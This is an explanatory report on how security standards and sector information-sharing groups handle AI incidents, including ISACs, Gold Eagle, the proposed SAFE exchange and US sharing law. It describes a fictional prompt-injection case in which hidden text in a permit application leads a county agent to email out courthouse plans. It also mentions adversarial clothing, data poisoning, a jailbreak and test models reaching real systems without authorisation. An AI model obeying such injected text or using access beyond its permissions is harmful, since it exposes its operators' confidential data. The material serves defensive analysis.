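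The Exchange also advertises participation in developing standards and regulations as a benefit for sponsors. Volunteers can take part without paying, so the advertised benefit may be little more than marketing. Still, a committee receiving the text would want to know which contributors work for sponsors.

### Devices with a model inside

A model in a household device comes under standards that contain little or nothing about AI. One example is a home security camera with a small model that distinguishes people from pets and alerts the owner when it detects a person.

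ETSI's baseline for consumer devices that connect to the internet is EN 303 645. Like EN 304 223, it began as a British code, in 2018, then became an ETSI specification in 2019 and a European Standard in 2020. Its provisions fall under 13 headings, including no universal default passwords, a way to report vulnerabilities, software updates, secure communication, software integrity and validation of input data. Britain later made three of these ideas compulsory for consumer devices: the ban on default passwords, a public contact for reporting flaws, and a published minimum period for security updates. Parts of a voluntary code on AI could also become compulsory.

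The Connectivity Standards Alliance, an industry group, published its IoT Device Security Specification in March 2024. It combines requirements from EN 303 645 with American and Singaporean ones, so that a manufacturer can go through one certification instead of several. Certification is voluntary and requires a unique identity for each device, secure storage of sensitive data, secure updates and a process for handling vulnerabilities.

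The EU's Cyber Resilience Act applies to most hardware and software products that can connect to a device or network. Manufacturers must assess the product's risks, ship it without known exploitable vulnerabilities and with secure default settings, protect the integrity of its programs and data, and provide security updates, normally for at least five years. As adopted in 2024, the law applies most of these duties from 11 December 2027. The standards that support it are arriving late. ETSI put 17 drafts into its approval process in August 2026 (Poireault, 2026, *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA*), and the first standard to support the law came out on 18 November (European Commission, *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*).

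All three apply to the camera's model insofar as it is a file on the device. The integrity rules apply if an attacker tries to replace the file with one that fails to detect people. EN 303 645 only recommends checking software at start-up, while the Cyber Resilience Act legally requires manufacturers to protect integrity in proportion to the product's risks. If researchers find a flaw in the model, the manufacturer needs a secure way to send out a corrected version. The Act can also cover a model that runs on a server, if the manufacturer is responsible for that software and the camera needs it for one of its functions.

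They do much less about how the model behaves. A burglar might wear a jacket with a printed pattern that makes the model classify him as a dog. Input validation won't help, because the image is valid. If someone poisoned the training data before the camera left the factory, a start-up check would confirm the poisoned model as genuine. The Cyber Resilience Act's risk assessment should in principle cover both attacks, since they defeat the camera's purpose, but the law doesn't specify how to test a model for them.

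prEN 18282 does contain such tests. It targets high-risk systems, which this camera probably isn't, but it allows other developers to use it too. For a device that is high-risk, meeting the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements can also satisfy the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement, as long as the manufacturer's declaration of conformity demonstrates the level of protection that the AI Act demands. The camera's maker could meanwhile apply EN 303 645 to the device and EN 304 223 to the model, which would at least require it to consider data poisoning and to design the system to withstand inputs like the jacket.

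## What sector information-sharing groups do about AI

An ISAC, or sector information-sharing group, tries to warn its members during an attack, because criminals can change a web address in minutes and a standard can take years to publish (ISO/IEC 27090 took four). It works out longer-lasting advice afterwards. In 2025 FS-ISAC, the financial sector's group, began holding calls within hours of an incident being announced, according to its *2025 Year in Review* (2026).

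Most ISACs are funded mainly by membership fees, and in return members hear about attacks on organisations like their own. FS-ISAC has more than 5,000 member firms in 75 countries. Two of its reports on North Koreans who pose as IT workers helped one firm identify somebody who had applied for 12 of its technical jobs. The Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), a division of CIS, serves US state, local, tribal and territorial governments.

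Members also have reasons not to report break-ins. A bank that admits to one may worry about its customers, its regulator and lawsuits, although US law has given companies some protection when they share threat information. ISACs try to make reporting safer by removing names and limiting who can see each report.

### From one infected Mac to a sector warning

In 2026 someone at an American public body that belonged to MS-ISAC searched for a free e-book and clicked on a result that criminals had pushed up the rankings. It led to a fake "prove you are human" page with instructions to paste a command into the Mac's Terminal. The command installed MacSync Stealer, a program that collects passwords, browser data and keys to cloud services. The organisation sent MS-ISAC a sample, according to the Center for Internet Security's *MacSync Stealer Campaign Impacting U.S. SLTT macOS Users* (2026).

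CIS analysts reconstructed the attack from two scripts in the sample. One contained an access key that researchers at the security company Sophos had already published from another sample, which used a different server. The criminals were evidently changing servers but keeping the key, so defenders could use it to recognise the group's other attacks, whereas the victim alone would probably have seen only one malicious website.

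MS-ISAC then sent its members more than 1,000 indicators of compromise (traces that suggest an attack) and a detailed report with recommendations. Its web-filtering service blocked over 2.5 million requests related to the campaign. One computer can make the same request many times, so this figure doesn't show how many people were protected.

CIS left the victim's name out of its public account, but omitting the name isn't always enough to hide a victim's identity. The criminals' server had written the victim's internet address into one of the scripts, so anyone who received the raw file might have traced it to the victim. In another case, described in the Center for Internet Security's *MS-ISAC Member-Reported Phishing Likely from Tycoon2FA PhaaS* (2025), the attacker had used the member's name in the text of a malicious link, and analysts had to replace it with a placeholder.

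ISACs also label reports under the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), which FIRST, an international forum of incident response teams, maintains. The label tells recipients how far they may pass the information on:

- TLP:RED is for the individual recipients only, such as the people on one call.
- TLP:AMBER allows recipients to inform colleagues and clients who need to know. A stricter version, AMBER+STRICT, excludes the clients.
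- TLP:GREEN allows sharing within the recipients' wider community, but not in public.
- TLP:CLEAR sets no limit. Health-ISAC, the health sector's group, and FS-ISAC have gone on using its older name, TLP:WHITE.

Anyone who wants to share more widely has to ask the source. The system depends on trust, because nothing technical stops a member from forwarding an email. The system also restricts what standards writers can use. An engineer who learns of a new attack from a TLP:AMBER report can't describe it in a public OWASP issue without the source's permission.

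Indicators usually travel from machine to machine. In STIX, a widely used format, each indicator has an identifier, a pattern to look for (such as a web domain or a file's hash) and the date from which it is valid. The sender can add an expiry date, a description, a confidence score and a TLP label. A member's security software can load a thousand indicators without anyone reading them. This speed matters because attackers may abandon a domain within days.

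### A fictional AI report

The MacSync campaign was only loosely connected with AI. In an earlier wave in December 2025, criminals used search advertisements to lead people to shared conversations on the real ChatGPT site, which then directed them to malicious pages (The Hacker News, 2026). A member could report an attack on its own AI system through the same steps, but the analysts would have less information to work with. The following case is fictional.

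Suppose a county planning office has an agent that checks applications for building permits. It can read the application, search the county's files and email the applicant. One application contains hidden text telling the agent to send the courthouse floor plans to an outside address. The agent attaches the plans to an email, but a mail filter blocks it. An employee investigates and finds the hidden text. Because the plans never reached anyone outside the county, this is a near miss, and the county could easily fix the problem without telling anyone.

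Instead, it sends MS-ISAC the application, the agent's log and the outside address. An analyst removes the county's name and the applicant's details, searches earlier reports and finds that another county has seen the same address. MS-ISAC distributes the address and the file's hash as indicators. Neither will be useful for long, because the attacker can open a new email account and save a slightly different file. An indicator for the hidden text would have the same weakness.

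The alert therefore needs advice that still works when the attacker changes these details. For ordinary software, the advice can be short. When a flaw in mMedica, a medical records product, exposed patient data, Health-ISAC (2025) recommended that members look for versions before 11.9.5 and upgrade. No upgrade removes prompt injection, so the MS-ISAC analyst could instead recommend that an agent working on one application have access only to that application's files, and that an employee approve every attachment.

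The first recommendation applies an existing item, CIS Safeguard 3.3, which restricts data access by need to know. A member can test this control by having the agent request the courthouse plans and confirming that the file system denies the request. Other counties can adopt the same control even if they have never seen the attacker's address.

### Advice on securing AI and warnings about attackers

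ISACs publish material on securing AI systems and on attackers who use AI. A bank that doesn't use AI can ignore the advice on securing it, but still has to deal with those attackers.

FS-ISAC issued its main warning about attackers' use of AI on 19 April 2026, after announcements that new AI models could find software flaws and chain them into working attacks. The warning, *Preparing the Enterprise for AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery* (2026), makes nine recommendations, most of them about ordinary security. They include assuming that attackers will exploit every flaw, fixing flaws within days instead of weeks, and letting no software fall more than two major versions behind. An auditor could easily check the last of these, which makes it much like an item in a security baseline.

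Some of the advice is hard to combine. FS-ISAC advises firms to patch faster, but also to wait before adopting new open-source software or models, so that there is time to find and fix flaws. A patch often arrives as part of a new version, and FS-ISAC doesn't suggest how long to wait. A firm would have to decide case by case whether updating or waiting is riskier.

FS-ISAC's AI Risk Working Group wrote *Charting the Course of AI* for firms that use AI themselves. Williams, in the *ABA Banking Journal*, describes its risk scenarios and eight questions for firms, including whether they train employees to work with AI. The paper is advice for executives and doesn't help with configuring an agent. Other FS-ISAC papers are more practical, such as a guide to assessing vendors of generative AI and a survey of attacks on AI and the controls against them. Health-ISAC shared seven of the papers with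 its members in September 2025, according to its *FS-ISAC Artificial Intelligence White Paper Series* (2025). Sharing the work makes sense because hospitals and banks buy some of the same AI products.

Health-ISAC also has an AI working group, which wrote *Policies and Safeguards for the Safe Use of AI*, published in April 2026. The paper pairs eight categories of risk with safeguards. For "shadow AI", meaning tools that employees use without approval, the safeguard is a way to detect them. The paper also includes a sample policy that a hospital can adapt, with a table of what staff may and may not do with public AI tools. Only one of the six people credited works at a hospital. Companies like AbbVie and Abbott, which employ two of the six, can probably spare a specialist more easily than a small clinic.

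In July, Health-ISAC followed this with a report on AI suppliers. It recommended continuous monitoring instead of a single assessment before purchase, and contracts that cover incident reporting and model updates, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Health-ISAC Report Warns Healthcare Leaders to Strengthen AI Supply Chain Oversight*. Health-ISAC covers attackers separately in its annual threat report, which ranked AI-enabled attacks among the sector's top concerns for 2026.

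In March 2026, the Center for Internet Security (CIS) published *Prompt Injections*, a paper for state and local governments on attacks against AI systems. *Prompt Injections* reports that attackers are already testing prompt injection as a way to steal information and get into networks. In a 2025 survey of 51 state and territorial chief information officers, 82% said employees used generative AI daily, up from 53% a year earlier, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use*. Among other recommendations, CIS advises these governments to adopt an acceptable use policy. Such a policy can keep confidential records out of an unapproved chatbot, but an approved assistant can still read a document that contains hidden instructions.

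The Center for Internet Security (CIS) has treated attackers' use of AI separately. In October 2026, its *Blog Posts* described how AI reduces the time and expertise people need to threaten public safety. A month earlier, CIS (2026) had announced a pilot with OpenAI and MS-ISAC on using AI for defence.

In *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, IT-ISAC, the technology companies' group, describes its AI work more in terms of meetings than publications. It says its members discuss AI-related threats in a technical committee and in special interest groups, and that it exchanges information with other sectors through the National Council of ISACs. IT-ISAC wrote the paper to oppose a US government proposal for a separate AI-ISAC, so it had a reason to stress how much it already does. The paper mostly covers AI as a tool for attackers, comparable to phishing or malware, with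 little about attacks on members' own AI systems.

Vehicle makers share information through Auto-ISAC, which has published best-practice guides on vehicle cybersecurity since 2016. The guides cover general subjects, such as incident response and secure development, that are as relevant to a driver-assistance model as to a car's other software.

### What hospitals know about their devices

FS-ISAC tells banks to replace technology that its maker no longer supports. Hospitals often can't do that with an old scanner. The machine may be very expensive and still take good images, and the hospital usually has to wait for the manufacturer to test and approve any software change. Taking the scanner out of service delays patients' treatment.

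Health-ISAC's *Exploring the Cybersecurity Roles of Manufacturers and Healthcare Organizations* divides a device's life into four phases, with different duties for the manufacturer and the hospital in each. As the manufacturer's support runs out, the hospital should assess the risk more often and decide whether it can accept continued use. If it keeps the device, it will probably have to put it on a separate part of the network. The same warning about AI-assisted attackers can therefore lead a bank to replace a machine and a hospital to isolate one.

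An AI model inside a medical device makes the device even harder to patch. ETSI recommends that developers repeat their security tests after a major model update, but a hospital also needs to know that the new version finds tumours as well as the old one did, which security staff can't judge alone. The Health Sector Coordinating Council, an industry body for the security of US healthcare, has a workstream on AI-enabled medical devices that brings together engineering, cybersecurity, regulatory and clinical teams, according to its *Health Sector Publishes Previews to AI Cybersecurity Guidances* (2025).

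People who work in a sector also know where AI is easy to overlook. A hospital may buy a records system without noticing that it contains another company's language model. The Health Sector Coordinating Council (2026) gave this sort of embedded software as an example when it published a guide to third-party AI in April. The guide covers the origin of data, hidden dependencies on other suppliers and monitoring after installation, according to the American Hospital Association (2026).

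The health groups align their guidance with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. This helps hospitals use the documents together, but it mainly spreads NIST's ideas to hospitals. Getting hospitals' knowledge to NIST often depends on individuals, such as a hospital engineer who sits on an ISAC working group and also comments on a NIST draft. Organisations can also report AI incidents to the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, through a voluntary process it published in January 2025.

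CIS has a more regular route from attack data to a baseline because it both runs an ISAC and writes a baseline. It uses its Community Defense Model to decide which Safeguards matter most, and the second version drew on MS-ISAC data and global threat reports, according to Government Technology. CIS advises organisations to begin with 56 of the 153 Safeguards, and attack data is a better basis for choosing them than opinion alone. CIS published a third version of the model in September 2026.

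Attacks on AI may not fit easily into this process. CIS based the second version on ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques maintained by the US non-profit MITRE, which has a separate catalogue, ATLAS, for attacks on AI systems. A model that counts only ATT&CK techniques could include the theft of the courthouse plans but omit the hidden text that caused it.

### Members-only material and the cost of joining

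Organisations outside an ISAC see only part of what it produces. Health-ISAC published a public version of its medical device report but keeps the full text for members. CIS also gives members incident findings and indicators that it leaves out of its public articles. Groups have a practical reason for this secrecy, because attackers can read public reports and change their methods, but it also keeps useful evidence from standards writers and organisations that can't afford the membership fee.

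MS-ISAC membership was free for more than 20 years because the US government paid for much of the group's work. In March 2025 the government announced a $10 million cut, and the remaining federal support ended on 30 September, according to Route Fifty's *Federal funding runs out for cyber info-sharing center* (2025). CISA offered grants, free tools and other services instead. MS-ISAC had introduced paid membership in June and became fully paid on 1 October. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the cheapest tier, for bodies with annual budgets under $25 million, was due to rise by $500, to $1,495 a year.

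MS-ISAC had 18,574 members on the day it lost its funding. By June 2026 it had 5,618, a fall of about 70%, according to Cybersecurity Dive. More than half of the remaining members belonged only because their state paid for all its local bodies. Washington State left because of a budget deficit, cutting off nearly 500 local organisations. Kentucky left after reviewing its own security programmes and deciding that membership wasn't worth the money.

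To soften the effect, the Center for Internet Security (CIS) gives free or discounted membership to 254 of the 1,592 members in the cheapest tier. It also cut staff and automated more of the work, which it says in *Impact of Federal Funding Cuts to the Value of MS-ISAC CTI* has offset the damage to its analysis. John Gilligan, the head of CIS, told Cybersecurity Dive that the threat information was as good as before. CIS has an incentive to say so because it needs to sell memberships, but the claim is plausible for conventional attacks. MS-ISAC still collects data from roughly 400,000 computers and other devices and nearly 1,100 network sensors, only slightly fewer than before.

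Sensors are less likely to detect an attack on an AI agent, because a hidden instruction in a permit application looks like ordinary text and the agent is using a valid account. MS-ISAC would probably learn of the attack only if an employee noticed something odd and reported it. With about 13,000 fewer member organisations, far fewer employees can make such a report.

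## Whether AI needs its own information-sharing body

The fictional county whose permit agent nearly emailed out the courthouse plans reported to MS-ISAC because it is a local government. But it probably bought the agent, and the seller may also have customers in hospitals and banks. The same hidden text might work on all of their agents, but MS-ISAC's alert would reach only other governments unless someone forwarded it. The company that makes the agent could tighten the default permissions for every customer at once, but it may not belong to any ISAC.

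Supporters of a separate body argue that AI incidents cross sectors, so the group that shares information about them should too. IT-ISAC, the technology companies' group, holds that the existing ISACs should do this work.

### Organising by sector or by technology

IT-ISAC argues that AI is one of many tools attackers use. Phishing and customised malware have no ISACs of their own, and an ISAC's analysts are valuable partly because they compare and rank all the threats their members face. A hospital with one security engineer needs to know whether to spend the week on prompt injection or on an old file server, and a body that deals only with AI can't answer that. IT-ISAC adds that the US government can already share any intelligence it has on AI threats through its existing channels for sensitive material.

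The argument is convincing for attackers who use AI, because a phishing email written by a language model reaches a bank in the same way as any other, and the bank defends itself with the same tools. The argument is weaker when AI systems themselves fail. An agent, unlike a phishing email, has a manufacturer who could change the product. Muncaster (2026), in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, also quotes Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs as saying that when a model finds and uses access it shouldn't have reached, there is no patch to issue and no vulnerability number to publish. An ISAC's system for distributing web domains and file hashes wouldn't help much in such cases.

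Reports about AI systems also need different handling from reports about ordinary software. If a model finds a flaw in a web server, the server's maker can fix it, and everyone who knows about the flaw should keep quiet until the fix is ready. If an agent sends out a confidential file, the code may have no flaw and there may be no fix to wait for. Other firms with similar agents benefit from hearing about it quickly, so they can cut their agents' permissions. Handling software flaws takes engineers who can check code and coordinate patches, while handling agent failures takes people who can read a log and work out which control was missing. So far, the US government has built a clearinghouse only for software flaws.

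### The AI-ISAC in the US Action Plan

The White House proposed an AI-ISAC in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) was to set it up with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the Office of the National Cyber Director. It would be the first ISAC for a technology instead of a sector, according to Cybersecurity Dive. AI companies would probably share threat information with each other and brief the government, which could then warn businesses in every sector about problems such as a weakness in a widely used model.

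In February 2026, Nick Andersen, a senior official at the US cybersecurity agency CISA, told reporters that a draft memo was moving through the government, with several options and no timeline. Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* reported that he wanted to avoid copying what private groups already do, and to get the design right so that industry wouldn't feel the need for "a separate, parallel group" later. Six months later, an industry alliance proposed such a group. The government doesn't seem to have launched the AI-ISAC or announced a date since.

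### Gold Eagle and the flaws that AI finds

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that gave the Treasury 30 days to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with other agencies. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure may take part voluntarily, according to the law firm Wiley's summary, *New AI Executive Order Addresses Frontier Models and Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities* (2026). The White House launched the clearinghouse on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle. Its partners include open-source software groups, according to Inside Privacy.

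Suppose four people run AI models over the same free software library. Three report the same flaw in different words, and the fourth reports a flaw that doesn't exist. The volunteer who maintains the library has to sort through these reports in the evenings, and may have 50 more waiting. Gold Eagle is meant to remove the duplicates, check which flaws are real, decide which matter most and help get patches to everyone affected. Reports come in through VINCE, which Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute already runs to coordinate vulnerability disclosure. Software ranks the reports and passes them to the institute's analysts.

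Gold Eagle can't order a company to fix anything (SC Media, *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination*, 2026). Steptoe, another law firm, lists its tasks under the order, and all of them concern software vulnerabilities. The county's near miss wouldn't obviously fit any of these tasks, because the mailbox, the file system and the agent's code all worked as their makers intended. Gold Eagle therefore doesn't do the job of an AI-ISAC.

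A month after the launch, Cybersecurity Dive asked outside experts whether Gold Eagle would help, and most had doubts. Alex Stamos, chief security officer of the AI coding security firm Corridor, saw no need for it. Congress had given the job to CISA, and he would rather restaff that agency and rebuild its relationships. Noah Ringler, a former AI policy lead at DHS, also thought the case for a separate clearinghouse was unclear. By then, industry had several clearinghouses of its own: Lightwell from IBM and Red Hat, Akrites from the Linux Foundation, and Athena from the software security firm Chainguard.

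Katie Moussouris, who runs the disclosure consultancy Luta Security, was more open to the idea but doubted the execution. Gold Eagle can stop agencies and companies from scanning the same code twice, but she said this "only works on the people inside the tent", and researchers elsewhere will carry on as before. She also said that the Carnegie Mellon team can't afford enough analysts, so reports could wait for weeks or months. The security company Mandiant found in March that patches arrived on average seven days after attackers had a working exploit, so a report that waits a month may come out too late to protect anyone.

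The choice of the Treasury drew objections too. Moussouris points out that software maintainers have decades of trust with the Carnegie Mellon team and working relationships with CISA, while the Treasury has neither, although CISA does help run the clearinghouse. The Treasury may have been chosen because large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos, an Anthropic model unusually good at finding software flaws. A commentary in CyberScoop, written shortly before the launch, warned that a clearinghouse in name only could end up working like a committee, holding meetings and stalling at the hard part.

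The experts thought the government could help most by telling people about patches. Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, said the government had an important role in telling people about a flaw and what to do about it. A water company can't easily judge whether a flaw in an obscure component affects its pumps, and federal agencies know which industries foreign hackers are currently targeting. Lorenc's company runs one of the rival projects and Stamos's sells related services, so neither is a neutral judge of whether the state should step in. Lorenc's support for a government role still deserves some weight, since he gave it despite his company's rival project.

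### What an early leak does

A database of unpatched flaws is also a target for hackers. Moussouris argues that they have little reason to break into a thousand software projects one by one when a single database holds the flaws of all of them.

Events at PHP in October 2026 gave an idea of the harm. Security researchers had used OpenAI and Google models to audit the programming language, which an estimated 70% of websites use, and reported two critical flaws. The project shipped emergency fixes on 21 October, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026), but word of the flaws had leaked early. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their own sites. By 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass exploitation,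 according to SC Media UK.

The people fixing a flaw have some control over the timetable until news of it leaks. After that, an attacker who has only heard a rumour can use a model to search the right part of the code for the flaw, and a website's owner has to choose between going offline and risking an attack. The owners who restricted their sites lost something even if no attacker ever targeted them.

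Every organisation that receives early notice of a flaw adds people who could leak it. A clearinghouse increases that risk if it spreads reports widely before a patch exists, and reduces it if it replaces a dozen informal email chains with a single careful one. The PHP case doesn't show which Gold Eagle would do. It does suggest that flaws in ordinary software and failures of AI agents should not share one exchange and one set of rules, because the early warning that helps with agents can be harmful with unpatched software.

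### SAFE, an exchange for AI failures

The Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 120 organisations, published a draft for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) on 4 August 2026. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat helped write it, according to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026).

Members would have to report an AI system that gets into someone else's system without authorisation, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects it has no permission. They would also have to report certain near misses. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) quotes the rule that "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable". An operator would therefore have to report an event even if its model mistook a real system for a simulation. This is plainly a response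 to the tests earlier in the year in which models entered real companies' systems.

The draft sets these deadlines, as Axios and Cybersecurity Dive describe them:

- The member tells affected organisations as soon as possible.
- It tells customers within 72 hours if there is a credible chance that their data got out.
- It sends SAFE a confidential first report within four business days.
- It publishes preliminary facts within 30 days, unless security, the law or an investigation prevents this.
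- It gives an update on repairs within 90 days.

The member must also keep evidence, including the prompts, the agent's tool calls, and the identities and permissions it used. In the county's case, this record would show that the agent had access to every file in the building when it needed only one application. SAFE's analysts might find the same fault in reports about agents from two other makers, and could then publish a test for it. The draft mentions reusable tests, detection rules and reference configurations as possible results. These are close to what CIS and OWASP need for their baselines. A public test based on several real failures would be better evidence than a committee's guess about what might go wrong.

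Krell argues that near misses may be the most useful incidents for an AI information-sharing body to circulate, because breaches make headlines but nobody publishes an account of an agent that tried to cross a security boundary and failed. A firm with a similar agent would want to know about the attempt before its own agent succeeds.

The draft proposes that no vendor or part of the industry control the findings. Government agencies could attend as "non-controlling observers". This may reassure companies that fear their regulator, but it also means that SAFE would have no power over a member that missed a deadline, except through whatever action the other members agreed to take.

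SAFE is modelled on the Aviation Safety Reporting System, through which American pilots report mistakes and near misses in confidence. TinyFish, a company that builds AI agents, argues that SAFE leaves out the parts that make the aviation system work. NASA, rather than the regulator, holds the pilots' reports and removes names before they enter the database. Pilots who report can also escape a penalty. No independent body holds SAFE's data yet, SAFE can't offer immunity, and the draft leaves regulators and injured parties with all their legal rights. A lawyer suing a company could therefore ask for the same log that the company saved for SAFE. A company that expects a lawsuit usually has to keep its logs anyway, so the main new risk is probably the written report explaining what it did wrong.

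Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been very little pushback and that people want to share. But it is easier for a firm to agree with a draft in August if its own agent hasn't yet caused an embarrassing incident. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not joined the alliance when it published the proposal, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). Without them, SAFE could still learn a lot from the firms that deploy agents, but it would miss most of what happens in the leading developers' test environments.

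In September, OpenAI announced its own reporting framework and disclosed six incidents (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*). That is welcome, but a company that reports on itself decides what counts as an incident and can't compare its logs with a competitor's. SAFE was still a request for comments in September, according to the Open Secure AI Alliance's page *AI security has to be built in the open*, and anyone can object to the text or propose changes on GitHub.

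Two earlier papers made related proposals. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) describes outsiders who find a flaw in a model and tell nobody, or tell only one developer when the flaw affects several. It recommends a Disclosure Coordination Center that would send a standard report to every affected company. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues) proposes a system like those that collect reports of harm in healthcare and transport, because many risks of AI appear only after release. Both plans avoid SAFE's weakest point, its dependence on developers' willingness to report on themselves.

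### The AI threat fusion center

An exchange that collects incident reports has little to work with if the incidents are very rare and very serious. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) addresses such cases, above all AI helping someone make a biological weapon. AI companies know what their models can do, but they can't see most of the information about what hostile states and groups are trying to obtain, because it is classified. Hersman proposes an AI threat fusion center to bring government and the developers together regularly.

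The main example is from June 2026, when the government forced Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5 and its safeguarded version, Fable 5, over what the company called a narrow jailbreak (a way around a model's restrictions). Access returned at the end of the month. Hersman calls this a "pickup game", in which both sides made up the rules as they went because they had no agreed facts or standing procedure.

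The fusion center is only a proposal, although Hersman cites similar ones, such as the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's proposal for a single federal point for information about AI risks. IT-ISAC's argument applies less to the fusion center than to the AI-ISAC, because a sector group with thousands of members is a poor place to share secret intelligence about weapons. But a center that talks mainly to a few frontier developers would not help the county or its agent, so it could at most supplement a broader exchange.

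### The government's side of the exchange

All these plans except SAFE need a government office that people want to talk to. For critical infrastructure, that office has been CISA, which has lost many staff. Cybersecurity Dive interviewed 14 representatives of the healthcare, water, energy and telecommunications sectors, along with former officials, and found that staff cuts and cancelled meetings had seriously weakened partnerships between government and industry. Michael Daniel, a White House cyber coordinator under President Obama, said CISA lacked "the bench strength" to help plan for AI threats, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026).

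The White House has since formed an AI task force and has left CISA out of its public discussions of the group. In *As the White House touts its AI task force*, Geller (2026) reports that experts said the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA. To put its decisions about AI into practice, the task force needs people who know whom to contact at operators such as water companies.

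CISA manages ANCHOR-CI, a new set of councils in which government and infrastructure operators discuss threats. It replaces CIPAC, a framework that DHS cancelled in March 2025, leaving operators without a formal forum for more than a year. According to CyberScoop, ANCHOR-CI has councils for the recognised sectors, for industry, for regions and for threats that cross sectors. The cross-sector councils could in principle discuss failures of AI agents, which would weaken the case for a new body. ANCHOR-CI is authorised for two years, and the DHS secretary may extend it.

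ANCHOR-CI's members don't get the liability protections that CIPAC gave them. Errol Weiss, chief security officer of Health-ISAC, told Smart Cities Dive that industry leaders had relied on those protections to speak candidly about sensitive weaknesses. WaterISAC's *CISA Announces New ANCHOR-CI System for Public-Private Infrastructure Security Collaboration* reports that an expert at the water sector's ISAC had the same worry and also disliked the limited terms. A hospital that would have described a near miss in a CIPAC meeting may now ask its lawyer first, and the lawyer will probably advise it to say less.

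### What the 2015 Act protects

The most important legal protection for sharing comes from the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The Act lets a company share "cyber threat indicators" and defensive measures with other companies or the government, and protects it from lawsuits over sharing that follows the Act's rules. It also exempts this sharing from antitrust law, exempts what companies send the government from freedom-of-information requests, and limits how regulators can use that information. Before sharing, the company must remove any personal information it knows is not directly related to the threat.

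Congress wrote the Act before companies had AI agents, so it isn't obvious that the Act covers AI near misses. It defines an indicator as information necessary to describe or identify such things as a vulnerability, a way of exploiting one, or the actual or potential harm from an incident. It defines a threat as an action on or through an information system that "may result" in an unauthorised effort to harm the system's security. Neither definition requires harm to have occurred, so the Act doesn't exclude near misses just because no harm occurred.

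The county's case fits the Act fairly well. The hidden text is a method of getting past a security control, and the outside address helps others recognise the attacker. The Act also covers tricking a legitimate user into helping an attacker, although a court might have to decide whether an AI agent is a "user".

Suppose a firm's agent, with no attacker involved, tries to log in to another company's server during a test and fails. The attempt probably counts as an unauthorised effort, because the definition doesn't seem to require a human attacker. But the Act protects sharing information about the attempt, not the attempt itself, so the other company could still sue over what the agent did. It would also learn from the firm's report which firm was responsible.

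A third agent has permission to delete old records and deletes current ones by mistake. Nobody did anything unauthorised in the usual sense, so a report of the incident may fall outside the Act. Other firms would learn a lot from it, because they may have given their own agents the same permission.

SAFE's demand for full records creates another difficulty, because a complete log of the county's agent would include the applicant's name, address and building plans, most of which are unnecessary for recognising the attack. The county would have to remove the unnecessary information before the Act protected the log, and might also remove the detail that explains the failure.

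### Lapses and extensions

The Act was due to last ten years and first expired during the government shutdown of autumn 2025. Congress has since kept it going with short extensions. *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) counts two lapses, while *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (Matishak, 2026) refers to a handful in two years. Information that companies shared before a lapse stays protected, but they can't count on protection for what they share during a lapse.

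The latest extension of the cyber threat-sharing law, part of a stopgap funding bill in September 2026, runs to 11 December. In November, a coalition of 35 industry groups asked Congress to renew the law's protections until 2035 through the annual defence bill, according to DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026). The Trump administration also wants a multi-year renewal. Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible, insists that any long renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

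On 8 December House leaders introduced another stopgap bill, which would extend the Act from 11 December to 19 March 2027. Congress had not passed it as of that day. Paul is leaving the chair, which may make a longer renewal easier next year.

These short extensions matter even when the Act doesn't lapse. A company that joins an exchange has to write procedures, train staff and sign agreements, but its lawyers can't promise that the protection will still exist in four months.

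### Whether firms share, and what would settle the dispute

The record of voluntary sharing with the government is mixed. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported in 2024 that the number of indicators shared through the government's automated exchange fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, partly because one large contributor stopped. The figures are old and measure volume more than usefulness. A single malware campaign like MacSync can generate many indicators, while a careful account of one agent's near miss would count as one report or not appear at all. Still, an exchange that depends so heavily on one member doesn't have the broad participation its founders wanted.

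There are hardly any figures for AI failures. The Linux Foundation says companies often investigate these incidents internally and keep what they learn to themselves. This is plausible, but the Foundation is also proposing the remedy. IT-ISAC gives no numbers for its members' discussions of AI threats. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading AI developers, warns that sharing depends on trust and quickly loses its value if participants fear the consequences. That would apply to an ISAC, an AI-ISAC or SAFE.

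A fairly cheap exercise could test IT-ISAC's claim. A county, a hospital and a bank would each send their own ISAC a report about the same fictional agent product, without telling the analysts that the reports are related. The organisers would measure how long it took for anyone to connect the reports, and for a warning to reach the product's maker and its customers in other sectors. A new body would add little if the ISACs managed this in a day or two through their national council, but the case for a common exchange would be much stronger if nobody connected the reports.

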